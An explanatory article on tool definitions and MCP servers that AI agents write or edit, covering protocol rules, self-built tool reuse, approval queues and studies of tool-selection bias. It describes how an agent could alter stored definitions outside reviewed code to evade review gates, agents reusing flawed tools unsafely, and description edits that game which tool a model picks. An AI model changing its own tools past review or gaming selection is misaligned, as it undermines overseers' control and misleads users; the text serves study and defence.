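# Tool definitions and Model Context Protocol servers created or edited by AI agents

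## What a tool definition is, and how an agent comes to write one

A tool definition is a short structured text that explains to a language model what a piece of software does and how to call it. It contains the tool's name, a plain-language description, and a machine-readable schema that lists the tool's parameters, their types and their permitted values. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses one action after another, depend on these definitions because the model usually does not see the software behind a tool.

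Programmers can write tool definitions by hand, and some agents can now write them too. These agents build new tools, rename or redescribe existing ones, and connect servers that supply their own definitions. A self-authored definition is one that an agent wrote or edited, for itself or for other agents. If the definition is stored, it outlasts the session that produced it and affects later sessions and other agents, sometimes without any change to the program code that people have reviewed.

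The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives tool definitions a common format and applications a common way to fetch them. In their July 2026 release announcement, its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### From the list of tools to a call

In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) starts from the fact that a model produces text and cannot act. To use a tool, the model writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and values for its parameters. The surrounding system holds the function and the credentials, and executes the call.

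MCP splits that surrounding system in two. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and sends their definitions on request. The client is the application that runs the model, fetches definitions from servers and passes them to the model. (In the specification the whole application is the "host", and a client is strictly the component that keeps up the connection to one server.)

Suppose a shop runs an assistant with an order-lookup tool, and a customer asks where order A-10482 is. The Model Context Protocol (2026) architecture overview sets out the cycle, which in this case runs as follows:

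1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its definitions.
2. The client combines the definitions from all its servers and puts them into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers, together with its instructions and the customer's question.
3. The model writes a call to the order-lookup tool with the order number as its argument.
4. The client sends that call to the server in a `tools/call` request.
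5. The server runs its function and returns the result. The client adds the result to the context, and the model writes either an answer or another call.

Some clients ask the user for permission before sending a tool call. Beretta, Carlock and Pease warn in *MCP Tools* that users sometimes accept every call without checking definitions, inputs or outputs.

Clients also differ in how many definitions they load at the start. Anthropic engineers have seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which models process text) before any optimization. Their remedy is a search tool that lets the model find definitions as it needs them. The model then reads fewer definitions, but it still reads a tool's definition before calling the tool.

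### One definition in full

The shop's order-lookup tool, an invented example, could have this definition. The format is JSON, a common notation for labelled values.

```json
{
  "name": "orders_lookup",
  "title": "Order lookup",
  "description": "Look up one order by its number. Returns its status and expected delivery date. Use this when a customer asks where an order is.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
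    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Order number from the receipt, e.g. A-10482"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "status": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["packing", "shipped", "delivered"]
      },
      "expected_delivery": { "type": "string" }
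    },
    "required": ["status"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
}
```

Each field has its own readers.

| Field | Who reads it | What they use it for |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Model, client, server | The model copies it into the call; the server matches it exactly |
| `title` | People | A display name in menus and dialogs |
| `description` | Mainly the model | Deciding whether and when to use the tool |
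| `inputSchema` | Model, server | The model fills in the parameters; the server checks them |
| `outputSchema` | Client, sometimes the model | Checking and interpreting the result |
| `annotations` | Client | Deciding, for instance, whether to ask the user first |

A tool description's most important reader is the model, though the *Tools* chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) labels the description only "human-readable". Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* explains that the client loads descriptions and schemas into the agent's context, where they steer its behaviour, and advises developers to write them as if explaining the tool to a new colleague. The short description next to `order_id` in the schema reaches the model in the same way.

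### What the current MCP rules require

The revision of the MCP specification in force in late 2026 is dated 28 July 2026 and replaced the one dated 25 November 2025. Granados (2026) names it as the latest version in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, written in September for the Agentic AI Foundation. The specification uses "must" for obligations, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions.

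The tools chapter of the Model Context Protocol requires a server to answer `tools/list` with the tools currently available to the requesting client. The list may change over time and may depend on the caller's permissions, but it must not differ between connections. If an agent edits a tool definition, a server that follows this rule cannot limit the edit to the connection on which the agent made it, so every caller with the same permissions gets the new text.

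The same sentence also forbids a list from varying as a side effect of other requests on the connection. Read literally, this would stop a server from adding a tool because an agent had just called a tool-creating function. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog states only the narrower rule that lists no longer vary per connection, and links it to the removal of sessions from the protocol. The rule therefore probably targets hidden session state, and a new tool that the server stores for all callers would count as permitted change over time, although the text allows either reading.

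A client does not have to fetch the list before every call. Each list comes with a time limit, in milliseconds, during which the client may treat its copy as fresh. The specification's running example is five minutes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), this limit is only a hint. The server may change its tools before the limit expires, and a client may keep using an expired copy if a new fetch fails. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can start a session with a tool list saved from an earlier one, though this feature is off by default for accounts outside a gradual rollout. Two agents can therefore use different versions of the same definition at the same time.

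Change notices shorten the delay for clients that ask for them. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) specifies that the client opens a long-lived stream and asks for notices of tool-list changes, and that the server acknowledges the request before sending anything else on that subscription. When the tools change, a server that has advertised the feature should send `notifications/tools/list_changed`. The message does not include the changed tool's name or its old or new wording, so the client has to fetch the list again and can work out what changed only if it kept the previous version. Delivery is "best effort", so the maintainers advise clients to check for changes themselves as well.

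Clients respond differently to the notice that a server's tools have changed. Claude Code refreshes the tools automatically, according to Anthropic. Users of the code editor Cursor complain in a forum thread, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, that the notice has no effect until they restart. Neither behaviour is a safeguard. In the official walkthrough, the application immediately refreshes its tools and updates what the model can use, without a person approving the new wording.

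Clients must treat annotations, the optional hints about a tool's behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In the example above, `readOnlyHint` marks the tool as read-only, so a client might skip its confirmation dialog. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) concede that an untrusted server can set this hint and still delete the user's files. If a tool has no annotations, the defaults treat it as one that modifies things, possibly destructively, and interacts with the outside world. The maintainers also observe that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed and draw no finer distinctions.

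The tools chapter applies this warning only to annotations, not to descriptions, although descriptions enter the model's context more directly. Its other advice includes showing users which tools the model can reach, asking for confirmation of sensitive operations and displaying a call's inputs before sending it. If a client follows this advice, the user can see that `orders_lookup` exists and what a particular call contains, but the advice doesn't require the client to show that someone has rewritten the tool's description.

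### Five ways to change what an agent can call

Agents already rewrite tool definitions as part of routine engineering. Anthropic's engineers paste transcripts of test runs into Claude Code and let it revise many tools at once, keeping descriptions and implementations consistent. Most of the advice in their article came from doing this repeatedly on internal tools. Here the agent edits software, but an agent may not need to do so to change a definition, depending on where the definition is stored.

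In FastMCP, a Python framework for building servers, the tool definition is part of the program. Beretta and colleagues show how one line above a function that adds two numbers turns it into a tool. The framework takes the tool's name from the function's name, its description from the docstring (a note at the top of the function) and its input schema from the parameters. Other servers build their tool lists from data they read while running.

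Adding a tool in FastMCP means writing a function, which changes a program file. A server that builds its tool list from another system can gain a tool without any change to its own files. Glama's *Dynamic Tool Updates* documents a server whose tools mirror remote decision services, which apply business rules on request. When someone deploys a new operation to those services, a new tool appears on the server without a restart, though code may well have changed at the remote end.

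Renaming a tool in FastMCP means renaming its function, while elsewhere it may mean changing only a stored value. Calls must match the tool's name exactly, so a call under the old name fails with an "unknown tool" error, and a permission rule that blocks the tool by its old name no longer applies. Names also affect which tool an agent selects. In Anthropic's tests, even whether a service's name came first or last had a noticeable effect.

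An agent in a FastMCP project changes a tool's description by editing the docstring, which alters a program file but none of its executable lines. According to the newsletter Next Gen Operator, GitHub's MCP server also lets an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program at launch) replace a description. The agent or its operator can then change the text without editing a program file.

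Changing a tool's schema changes which arguments the model supplies. FastMCP generates the schema from the function, so changing the schema means changing the code. If the schema is a separate document, an agent can add a parameter or widen the permitted values without changing the function. The server must still validate its inputs, which limits the damage, but a check that uses the edited schema will accept whatever the edit allows.

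Connecting a server brings in all its definitions at once. The client needs only a configuration entry with a web address or a launch command, and no program file changes unless the agent also writes the server. In Claude Code the entry can go into `.mcp.json`, a file in the project's folder that teams commit to their repository, or into `~/.claude.json` in the user's home directory. The standard command for adding a server writes to the home directory file by default.

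### Why a review of code can miss the change

The argument is easier to check in symbols. Let W be the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training; I its instructions; C the conversation so far, including tool results; and D the text of all the tool definitions in its context. The model picks its next action a, which may be an answer or a call, with probability

P(a | W, I, C, D).

Replacing D with D′ while holding the other three fixed will generally change this distribution. Some edits have no effect, such as a new display title when the client never passes titles to the model. For example, after Anthropic launched Claude's web search tool, the model kept adding "2025" to its queries, which biased the results, and engineers corrected this by improving the tool's description. Controlled experiments have since measured how much a description's wording shifts a model's choices.

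Now let R be the code in the reviewed repository, and S everything outside it that feeds into the definitions: database rows, environment variables, local settings, the replies of remote servers. The definitions that the model receives are a function of both,

D = f(R, S).

A review gate is a step at which a person or a separate check must approve a change before it takes effect. A gate on code is triggered when the code changes. If a tool definition also depends on an input outside that code, an agent can change the definition by changing only that input. A comparison of the old and new code then shows no difference, so nobody is asked to approve the new definition.

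Suppose the shop keeps its tool descriptions in a database so that support staff can edit them without a new software release. An agent with write access adds a sentence to the entry for `orders_lookup`: "Prefer this tool to `returns_start` when a customer complains about a late delivery." The lookup function is unchanged and its tests still pass, but customers who would have been offered a return may now get a status report.

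Whether a configuration entry gets reviewed depends on where it is stored. An entry in a committed `.mcp.json` appears in the team's review, and Claude Code also holds the server as pending until the user approves it. An entry in the home directory bypasses the team's review. For a remote server, even a committed entry gives only partial protection, because the reviewer has approved only an address. The server's operator, or an agent working for the operator, can rewrite every description served from that address while R stays the same on the client's side.

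If the team keeps the definitions in the repository and the server builds its list from them alone, D no longer depends on S, and D = f(R). The agent's extra sentence about late deliveries then appears as a changed line with an author and a date, and needs approval like any other change. Review guarantees only that the reviewer can see the line, and one who skims docstrings as mere comments may still approve it. The guarantee also fails if the running server accepts replacement definitions from elsewhere. Next Gen Operator's checklist for tool descriptions includes checking whether the text is in source control and reviewed like code, and whether configuration fetched over the network can change it at runtime.

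## Agents that build a tool during a task and reuse it later

Alita, a general-purpose agent presented in 2025, starts with very few tools and writes others when a task needs them. When a script works, Alita wraps it as an MCP tool and keeps it for later tasks. Its developers' main argument for this design is that nobody can foresee every tool such an agent will need. Alita produces both the code and the definition of these tools itself, though agents can also gain tools by installing servers that other people wrote.

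### From a missing ability to a stored tool

Suppose a user asks the agent to unpack a tar archive, a single file that bundles many others, and the agent has no tool for this. Alita then goes through the following loop:

1. The manager agent, which directs the work, sends the task and a description of its current abilities to a model with a special prompt. The model answers whether a tool is missing and, if so, outlines one. The developers added this step because language models tend to overrate what they can do.
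2. A second agent searches the web, including GitHub, for open-source code that could help.
3. A script generator writes the tool's code from the outline and the search results. It also writes one script that installs what the code needs and another that cleans up afterwards.
4. Alita runs the code in a separate environment. If the run fails, the model revises the code. If Alita cannot set up the environment after several attempts, it discards the tool and logs the failure.
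5. If the run gives the expected result, Alita wraps the script as an MCP tool, complete with a definition, and stores it in an internal registry.
6. In a later task, the model finds the stored definition and calls the tool without writing the code again.

One successful run shows that the code can do the task at hand, but not that it handles other inputs safely. It also does not test the description, on which every later use depends. The separate environment provides only limited protection, because Alita uses Conda, which keeps the software packages of different projects apart, rather than containers, which can also restrict the files that a program reaches.

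Some agents define a tool before writing its code. *Mem²Evolve* (2026), which also makes MCP tools, uses a tool-creation prompt that gives the model a name, a description, the parameters and the core logic, and asks for code that fits them. The code and description probably match better at first as a result, but after later repairs to the code they may no longer match.

The same prompt tells the model to prioritize a correct solution to the current task over generality. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) criticizes earlier tool-making agents for doing this, because code that fits only one problem cannot be reused for the next. The agent in that paper tests and reviews each new tool, and an offline step later generalizes what it has stored. A tool needs some generality to be worth storing, but the more general it looks, the more information a later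 model needs about where it stops working.

Agents also save code without any of these mechanisms. In *CUAWright* (2026), an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked through OSWorld 2, a set of computer-use tasks, with a folder where it could keep files. It saved at least one piece of code in 89 tasks (84.8%). In one task, to find a user's 2024 medical records among the files on a desktop, it wrote a script that merged all the images into one picture and read them together, which was much faster than opening each one.

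The agent created 776 executable files, and 192 of them (24.7%) appeared in at least two separate commands, which could both come from the same task. The files have no tool definitions, so another agent would have to read the code to learn what it does. The figures show how readily a 2026 model builds tools for itself, but they provide little evidence about whether later tasks benefit.

### What stands between writing a tool and using it

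Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has one of the shortest processes for writing a tool and then using it. Its *Meta-Tooling Example* gives an agent an editor, a shell and a tool named `load_tool`. When a user asks for a tool that counts characters, the agent writes `custom_tool_0.py`, a file containing the function and its definition. It then calls `load_tool`, which validates the specification and adds the new tool to the agent's registry, so the agent can call it immediately. The agent has instructions to handle every step itself, including naming the tool.

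Validating a tool's specification can catch a malformed schema but not a wrong answer. In the documented run, the new tool reports 35 characters and 4 punctuation marks in "Hello, Strands! How are you today?", which has 34 and 3. The printed code would count correctly, so the model may have passed an extra character, or someone may have edited the example by hand. Either way, no step in the process would have caught the mistake. Strands Agents suggests automated tests and version control as possible extensions.

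The example also generates the name `custom_tool_0`, which doesn't indicate what the tool does. A model that later receives the tool can determine this only from the description and the schema.

The AI Meta MCP Server lets any model that connects to it over MCP create tools. Its developer, alxspiker, explains in *AI Meta MCP Server* that the model calls `define_function` to create a tool, which is then ready for use. The tool's code runs in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach. The default settings allow JavaScript and block Python and shell commands.

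By default, the server also keeps new tools between sessions in the data file `tools.json`, so anyone who reviews only its program code will miss every tool a model adds.

According to alxspiker, a person must explicitly approve both the creation and the execution of a tool. The project description does not specify which component requests approval, and none of the five settings it lists concerns approval. The safeguard may be the confirmation dialog that a client such as Claude Desktop shows before a tool call. If so, its strength depends on the client, and a user who had set the client to always allow `define_function` would no longer see a new tool before it took effect.

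### Queues for approval

A stricter review process holds the agent's draft in a queue until someone has looked at it. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two agents that can learn from their own work, have such queues for skills. A skill is a document with instructions for a recurring task, sometimes accompanied by scripts. The agent sees the names and descriptions of its skills and loads the full text of one when needed. Skills are not MCP tools, but the agent also selects them by name and description, which it can write itself.

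OpenClaw changed its default approval policy for skills more than once in 2026. When it introduced its Skill Workshop, a request for a new skill created a pending proposal and didn't change the live skills. OpenClaw's May documentation also lists "pending" as the default. By October the default had reversed. According to an independent guide, also titled *Skill Workshop*, version 2026.10.4 let a background process create and edit skills directly after a substantial piece of work. Users who wanted to review every change had to alter two settings.

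A beta release on 15 October then removed the queue. The upgrade's repair command turned off background learning for users who had chosen the queue, according to a warning in the guide.

By late November the queue was available again as an option. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* describes a default mode in which a background run reviews a conversation after ten model iterations and saves whatever seems worth keeping. Each change takes effect immediately, but OpenClaw first saves the previous version so the user can undo the change, and it blocks the change if a security scanner reports a critical finding, such as a password in the text.

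Users can undo a background change only if they notice it. The control panel shows a short notification after such a change, but chat channels show none unless the user turns notifications on. Until the user reverses the change, a faulty skill can affect every task that uses it. Skills that the agent has written for itself also bypass the lists that operators use to limit which skills an agent may use.

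In the optional "propose" mode, background reviews save drafts without changing anything live. When a draft revises an existing skill, the control panel compares it with the current text, and the user applies or discards it. Alternatively, the agent can read the drafts in chat, merge related ones and recommend which to keep. It saves only what the user approves, but the user then relies partly on the agent's account of its own work. The mode does not apply to skills that the agent writes at a user's request.

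The queue in Hermes Agent covers more changes. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes a setting, `write_approval`, that holds every change the agent makes with its skill-editing tool for the user's approval, whether a user asked for the change or a background review proposed it. The user can list the pending changes, read the full diff, and approve or reject them one at a time or all together. Messaging apps show a shortened diff, so a careful reviewer needs the command line or the file itself. The setting is also off by default.

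Nous Research keeps the approval setting separate from a scanner that searches agent-written skills for dangerous patterns, so turning on one does not turn on the other. The approval setting also covers only one editing tool, and an agent with general shell access could presumably use the shell to change the same files without approval. If the files were signed with a key that the agent does not hold, a client that checked the signature could at least detect such an edit.

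Here is how the five systems treat a new tool or skill:

| System | What the agent writes | Automatic check before use | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alita | MCP tool | A successful run | Not part of the described loop |
| Strands Agents example | Python function and definition | Valid specification | None |
| AI Meta MCP Server | MCP tool | None described | Required, by an unspecified mechanism |
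| OpenClaw | Skill | Format check and security scan | Optional, for background changes |
| Hermes Agent | Skill | Advisory style check; separate scanner setting | Optional, for all changes through the skill-editing tool |

### What agents gain from their own tools

Alita's developers tested reuse by giving weaker agents the tools that Alita had made while working on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning. An agent running GPT-4o answered 27.9% of the questions without these tools and 33.9% with them. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 21.8% to 29.1%.

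On the hardest level, the smaller model's score tripled from 3.85% to 11.54%, or from one correct answer to three out of 26. A larger problem with the whole experiment is that the developers tested the tools on the same benchmark the tools came from. The gain shows that one agent's work can help another with the same questions, but not whether the tools would help with new ones.

The evidence from an Amazon warehouse is stronger. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms at the dock where packages leave the building. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, such as whether a metric has crossed an alert threshold. In the earlier version, for every alarm, a sub-agent wrote new code for each decision point it reached, which took 10 to 20 model turns. The new version calls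 a finished tool instead.

Unlike Alita, the Amazon system makes its tools before deployment. For each decision point, one model works through three past cases and records its code, the data formats it encountered and whether its answer was right. A second model writes a tool from that record and the text of the procedure. The pipeline runs the tool on labelled cases. If the tool fails any of them, a model diagnoses the failures and the second model rewrites the code, for up to three rounds.

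When the tool-maker had only the text of the procedure, it had a 75.7% chance of producing a tool that passed every case in a separate test set. The recorded runs and the repair rounds raised that chance to 94.5%. In the library that Amazon deployed, 42 of the 44 tools passed every test case. Alita, by comparison, can keep a tool after a single good run.

In production, the median time per alarm fell by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, the share of wrong results fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. The paper's headline figure, an error reduction of up to 53%, comes from the second model. That is 13 or 14 fewer wrong results per 1,500 alarms, which may still matter where a wrong diagnosis can shut down equipment.

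People still make two important decisions in this system. First, they write the procedure, which determines which tools exist. The agent also has little freedom to shape the definitions, because every tool takes the same kinds of input and returns the same kinds of result. Second, people must approve each corrected version of a tool after it passes the tests, although a monitoring agent can flag the faulty tool and the pipeline can write the correction.

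The tests missed some faults. One tool passed its offline evaluation even though its data source reported all events so far and the procedure required only those still active. The monitoring agent flagged the tool because it returned an unusually high share of positive results. In another case, a data source silently switched from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75. The tool's behaviour drifted without any edit to its code or definition, so comparing definitions would not have revealed the change.

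Kujanpää and colleagues have tried the method on only one application, and they cannot yet guarantee that the system would catch every failure without human review. That application also depends on a written procedure, a stable set of data sources and thousands of labelled cases. These conditions are unusually good, and an agent that improvises a tool during an unfamiliar task has none of them.

Tools can also transfer ability between models. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method for training one model both to make tools and to use them. The method rewards a tool made for simple tasks if it also works on harder ones. The paper reports that tools made by a 4-billion-parameter model let a 350-million-parameter model, with no further training, match the performance of a 30-billion-parameter tool writer.

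However, code is not always the best form for a lesson. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) reports that rewriting an agent's learned procedures as Python tools lowered accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and task, compared with having a separate model call carry them out. Amazon's thresholds are easy to express in code, but a step that calls for judgement may not be.

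### When an agent reuses a flawed tool

When an agent reuses a tool it built, it also reuses any flaws in that tool. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how often this leads to unsafe results. They use the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to its own model, memory, tools or workflow lead to undesirable outcomes, even when no attacker is involved.

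The first experiment with tools followed Alita's design. Each of its 25 test cases targeted a different type of software vulnerability and consisted of two similar tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a chance to create an MCP tool. The second could expose a security problem if the agent used that tool carelessly or the tool itself was flawed.

In one case, the user's first task for the agent is to extract a tar archive to a given folder. The agent might write a tool named `extract_tar`, with the description "Extract a tar archive to a folder" and two parameters, `archive` and `folder` (a definition invented here for illustration). An archive stores a path with each file, and the simplest code appends that path to the folder's path. If the folder is `/srv` and the stored path is `notes.txt`, the tool correctly writes `/srv/notes.txt`.

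In the second task, the user asks the agent to extract `a.tar` to the current folder. The archive might contain an entry with the path `../etc/passwd`. The two dots mean "one folder up", so if the current folder is `/srv`, the path leads to `/etc/passwd`, where Unix systems list user accounts. If the agent has enough permissions, the tool overwrites that file. A safe tool would work out each entry's final path first and reject any entry outside the chosen folder.

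The safe and unsafe versions of `extract_tar` can have the same accurate description and the same schema, and both pass a test with an ordinary archive. A model that reuses the tool in a later task therefore cannot tell from the definition whether it includes the safety check. If the model wrote new code for that task instead, it would at least have the code in its context.

Shao and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge what happened in the second task. It assigned each unsafe outcome to one of two causes. Either the tool from the first task was itself vulnerable, or the tool was sound and the agent applied it unsafely, typically by omitting a security check between steps. The eight tested models had the following rates:

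| Model | Unsafe outcomes | Flawed tool | Unsafe use of a sound tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Mean | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

The paper's introduction reports vulnerable tools in "over 76%" of cases, but the results table shows exactly 76% for the worst model and a mean of 65.5%.

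The split between the two causes is perhaps more useful than the total. Nearly half of the unsafe outcomes came from unsafe uses of sound tools, which even a perfect inspection of each tool's code at creation would not have prevented. An approval queue that shows a reviewer only the new tool has the same limitation, because the reviewer does not yet know which tasks agents will use it for.

The exact rates are uncertain because each model was tested on only 25 cases, so a single case changes its rate by four percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 37% to 73% for 14 unsafe outcomes out of 25, and about 57% to 89% for 19 out of 25. These intervals overlap considerably, so the order of the models means little. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest rate, was also the judge.

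The results table also has no rate of unsafe outcomes for agents that attempted the second task without a stored tool. Some of them would surely have written unsafe code from scratch. The experiment shows that unsafe outcomes were common when agents made and reused tools, but it does not separate the effect of reuse from the models' general weakness at writing secure code.

Shao and colleagues also wrote five more realistic cases by hand. In one, an agent builds a general-purpose tool for finding personal information in customer data. The code contains a fixed list of what to look for, including names and phone numbers. The agent later uses the tool to anonymize medical data, but the tool leaves ages and postal codes in place, which could allow someone to identify the patients.

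The tool's definition matters more in this case than in the archive case. A description such as "finds names and phone numbers in customer records" would have given the later model a reason to check whether the tool suited medical data. A broader one, such as "finds personal information", would make the mistake more likely. The main experiment does not measure this kind of error because its two categories cover only flaws in the code and in its use, not the accuracy of descriptions.

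### Malicious code in a project that an agent turns into a tool

Agents such as Alita look for existing code before they write their own, so the tools they build can contain someone else's malicious code. In their second experiment, Shao and colleagues inserted harmful code into eight popular GitHub projects to produce 371 samples. They converted each altered project into one long text and gave it to a model, as though an agent had found it online. They measured how often the model recognized a risk and refused to wrap the project as an MCP tool.

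The models rarely refused. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused one of the 371 samples (0.27%). GPT-4o mini refused 2.16%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.70% and Qwen2.5-72B 4.85%. Qwen3-235B did best, refusing 27 samples (7.28%). The paper's introduction reports a failure rate of nearly 93% for this experiment, but that is the rate for Qwen3-235B alone. The average across the six models was about 97%.

Adding a short instruction to assess the project's safety and refuse to package an unsafe one raised the refusal rate of Qwen3-235B from 7.28% to 69.0%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2.70% to 68.5%. The models evidently had some ability to recognize the danger but had not used it without the instruction. Qwen3-235B still accepted about 115 of the 371 malicious samples. The higher refusal rates do not by themselves prove better detection, because the instruction may also make a model refuse more harmless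 projects.

For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose a two-stage check. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, would look for vulnerabilities before a tool enters the collection. A judge model would then reassess the tool's safety whenever an agent wanted to reuse it in a new context. The first stage could catch the missing path check in `extract_tar`, and the second could catch the transfer from customer data to medical data.

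They did not test this proposal. The second stage relies on a model to notice risks that the tested models often missed, and it would add time and cost to every reuse. Their deployment checklist adds other safeguards, including strict sandboxing, a permanent log of self-modifications, a tested way to roll back, and human approval for high-stakes actions. OpenClaw's saved versions and undo button resemble the rollback item. Another item is an automatic evaluation before a changed component goes live. Amazon's held-out tests come close to this, but they check whether a tool gives the right verdict, not whether it is secure.

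The models in both experiments date from 2024 and 2025. A follow-up from Shanghai AI Laboratory, with several of the same researchers, covers somewhat newer ones. In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, dated February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assessed 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for a range of risks. They conclude that unsafe tool reuse persists at "non-negligible levels" and that safety reminders in the prompt give only superficial protection.

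That conclusion is less hopeful than the jump to 69.0% in the earlier experiment, but the two are compatible. An agent instructed to inspect a stranger's project has a clear time to do it, just before packaging the project. When an agent reuses a tool from its own collection, there is no set time for inspection unless the system creates one, and a general safety reminder does not identify which old tool is suspect.

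## How the wording of a definition changes which tool a model picks

A stored tool affects later work only when a model picks it. An agent that edits one tool's definition influences how often later sessions use that tool and the other tools.

### Search first, then choice

With a handful of tools, the client can put every definition into the model's context. With thousands, a search program first draws up a shortlist. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, a study from Microsoft, used a typical version of this search on ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools:

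1. The program compares the request with each tool's description in two ways. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, rewards shared words, especially rare ones. Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can also match "parcel" with "delivery".
2. It rescales both scores to the same range and adds them with fixed weights. A weight of 0.2 for BM25 and 0.8 for embeddings worked best.
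3. The twenty tools with the highest totals go to the model.
4. The model reads their definitions and picks one.

A tool whose description scores badly in the search never reaches the model, however clear its name and schema are. Some search programs also index names, but the description matters most at this stage. Once a tool is shortlisted, its name, description and schema can all affect the model's choice.

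For that choice, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, use a standard statistical model. Each tool i has a score uᵢ, the sum of an effect of its wording and an effect of its place in the list. With m tools, the probability of picking tool i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₘ)).

Every tool's score appears in the denominator, so raising u₁ lowers the probability that the model picks any other tool, even though the other definitions haven't changed. The formula describes the choices that researchers observe, not what happens inside the language model.

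Names and descriptions partly duplicate each other. According to *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B still scored 0.78 without any descriptions, and it lost only two points when tools had opaque names but kept their descriptions. But some tools depend on their descriptions. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls, removing descriptions lowered the score of the larger Qwen3.5-27B by 0.23.

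### Two identical tools, one edited description

*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also circulates as *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, uses test cases from the same benchmark. Each case has a request and one tool that can fulfil it. The researchers added a copy of the tool with an edited description and put a digit at the end of each name to tell the two apart. They showed every pair in both orders, which gave 516 cases.

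The researchers counted a tool as correctly used if the model called it at least once with the right arguments and never with wrong ones. The table shows how often the models correctly used the edited copy, as a multiple of how often they correctly used the original. Where the researchers tried several wordings of one kind, the table gives the one they later used to compare ten models.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
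|---|---|---|
| Claim that the tool is the best and deserves priority | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Longer text | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Mention of a well-known company | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| Claim about the number of users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Casual tone | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Added translation | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Several edits combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

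Adding an unsupported claim of superiority to a tool's definition raised its use far more than adding a usage example, even though an example helps the model call the tool. Across all ten models, the copy edited only to add that claim had a correct usage rate of 81.8%, against 7.3% for the original. The copy with the combined edit had a smaller lead over the original, 56.3% to 18.3%, so its more than tenfold advantage with GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B is not typical of the ten models.

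The models' success rate hardly changed. With the combined edit, GPT-4.1 called at least one of the two copies correctly in 80.6% of cases, compared with 81.0% when both had the original text. An operator who watched only the success rate would not notice that nearly all the traffic had gone to one tool.

A tool's position also affects whether a model picks it. Given two copies of a tool with the same description, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Some of this gap may come from the names, because another team found on the same benchmark that ending a tool's name in "1" or "2" could drastically change how often a model picked it.

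### Five equal tools and 1,000 requests

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite a tool's name and description over ten rounds so that the tool would be picked more often. After each round, the model received the share of 100 requests for which the tool was picked. The tests covered ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email validation, with five suitable tools for each. The researchers shuffled the order of the tools to cancel the effect of position.

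In the test with DeepSeek's chat model, the rewritten tool's average share of requests rose from 20.2% to 81.6%. If five equal tools split 1,000 requests evenly, a rise to that share would take one tool from 200 requests to 816. The other four would drop from 200 each to an average of 46, losing 77% of their traffic without any change to their own definitions.

Other models shifted less. The last column assumes that every request leads to a call and that the four unedited tools split the remaining calls equally.

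| Model | Requests to the edited tool | Requests to each other tool |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 816 | 46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 736 | 66 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 507 | 123 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 487 | 128 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 459 | 135 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 340 | 165 |

In the choice formula, the DeepSeek result means that exp(u₁) grew about 17.7-fold. If all five tools received equally effective edits, every term would grow by the same factor and each tool would again get 200 requests. The providers would gain no requests, and the model would probably have more text to read.

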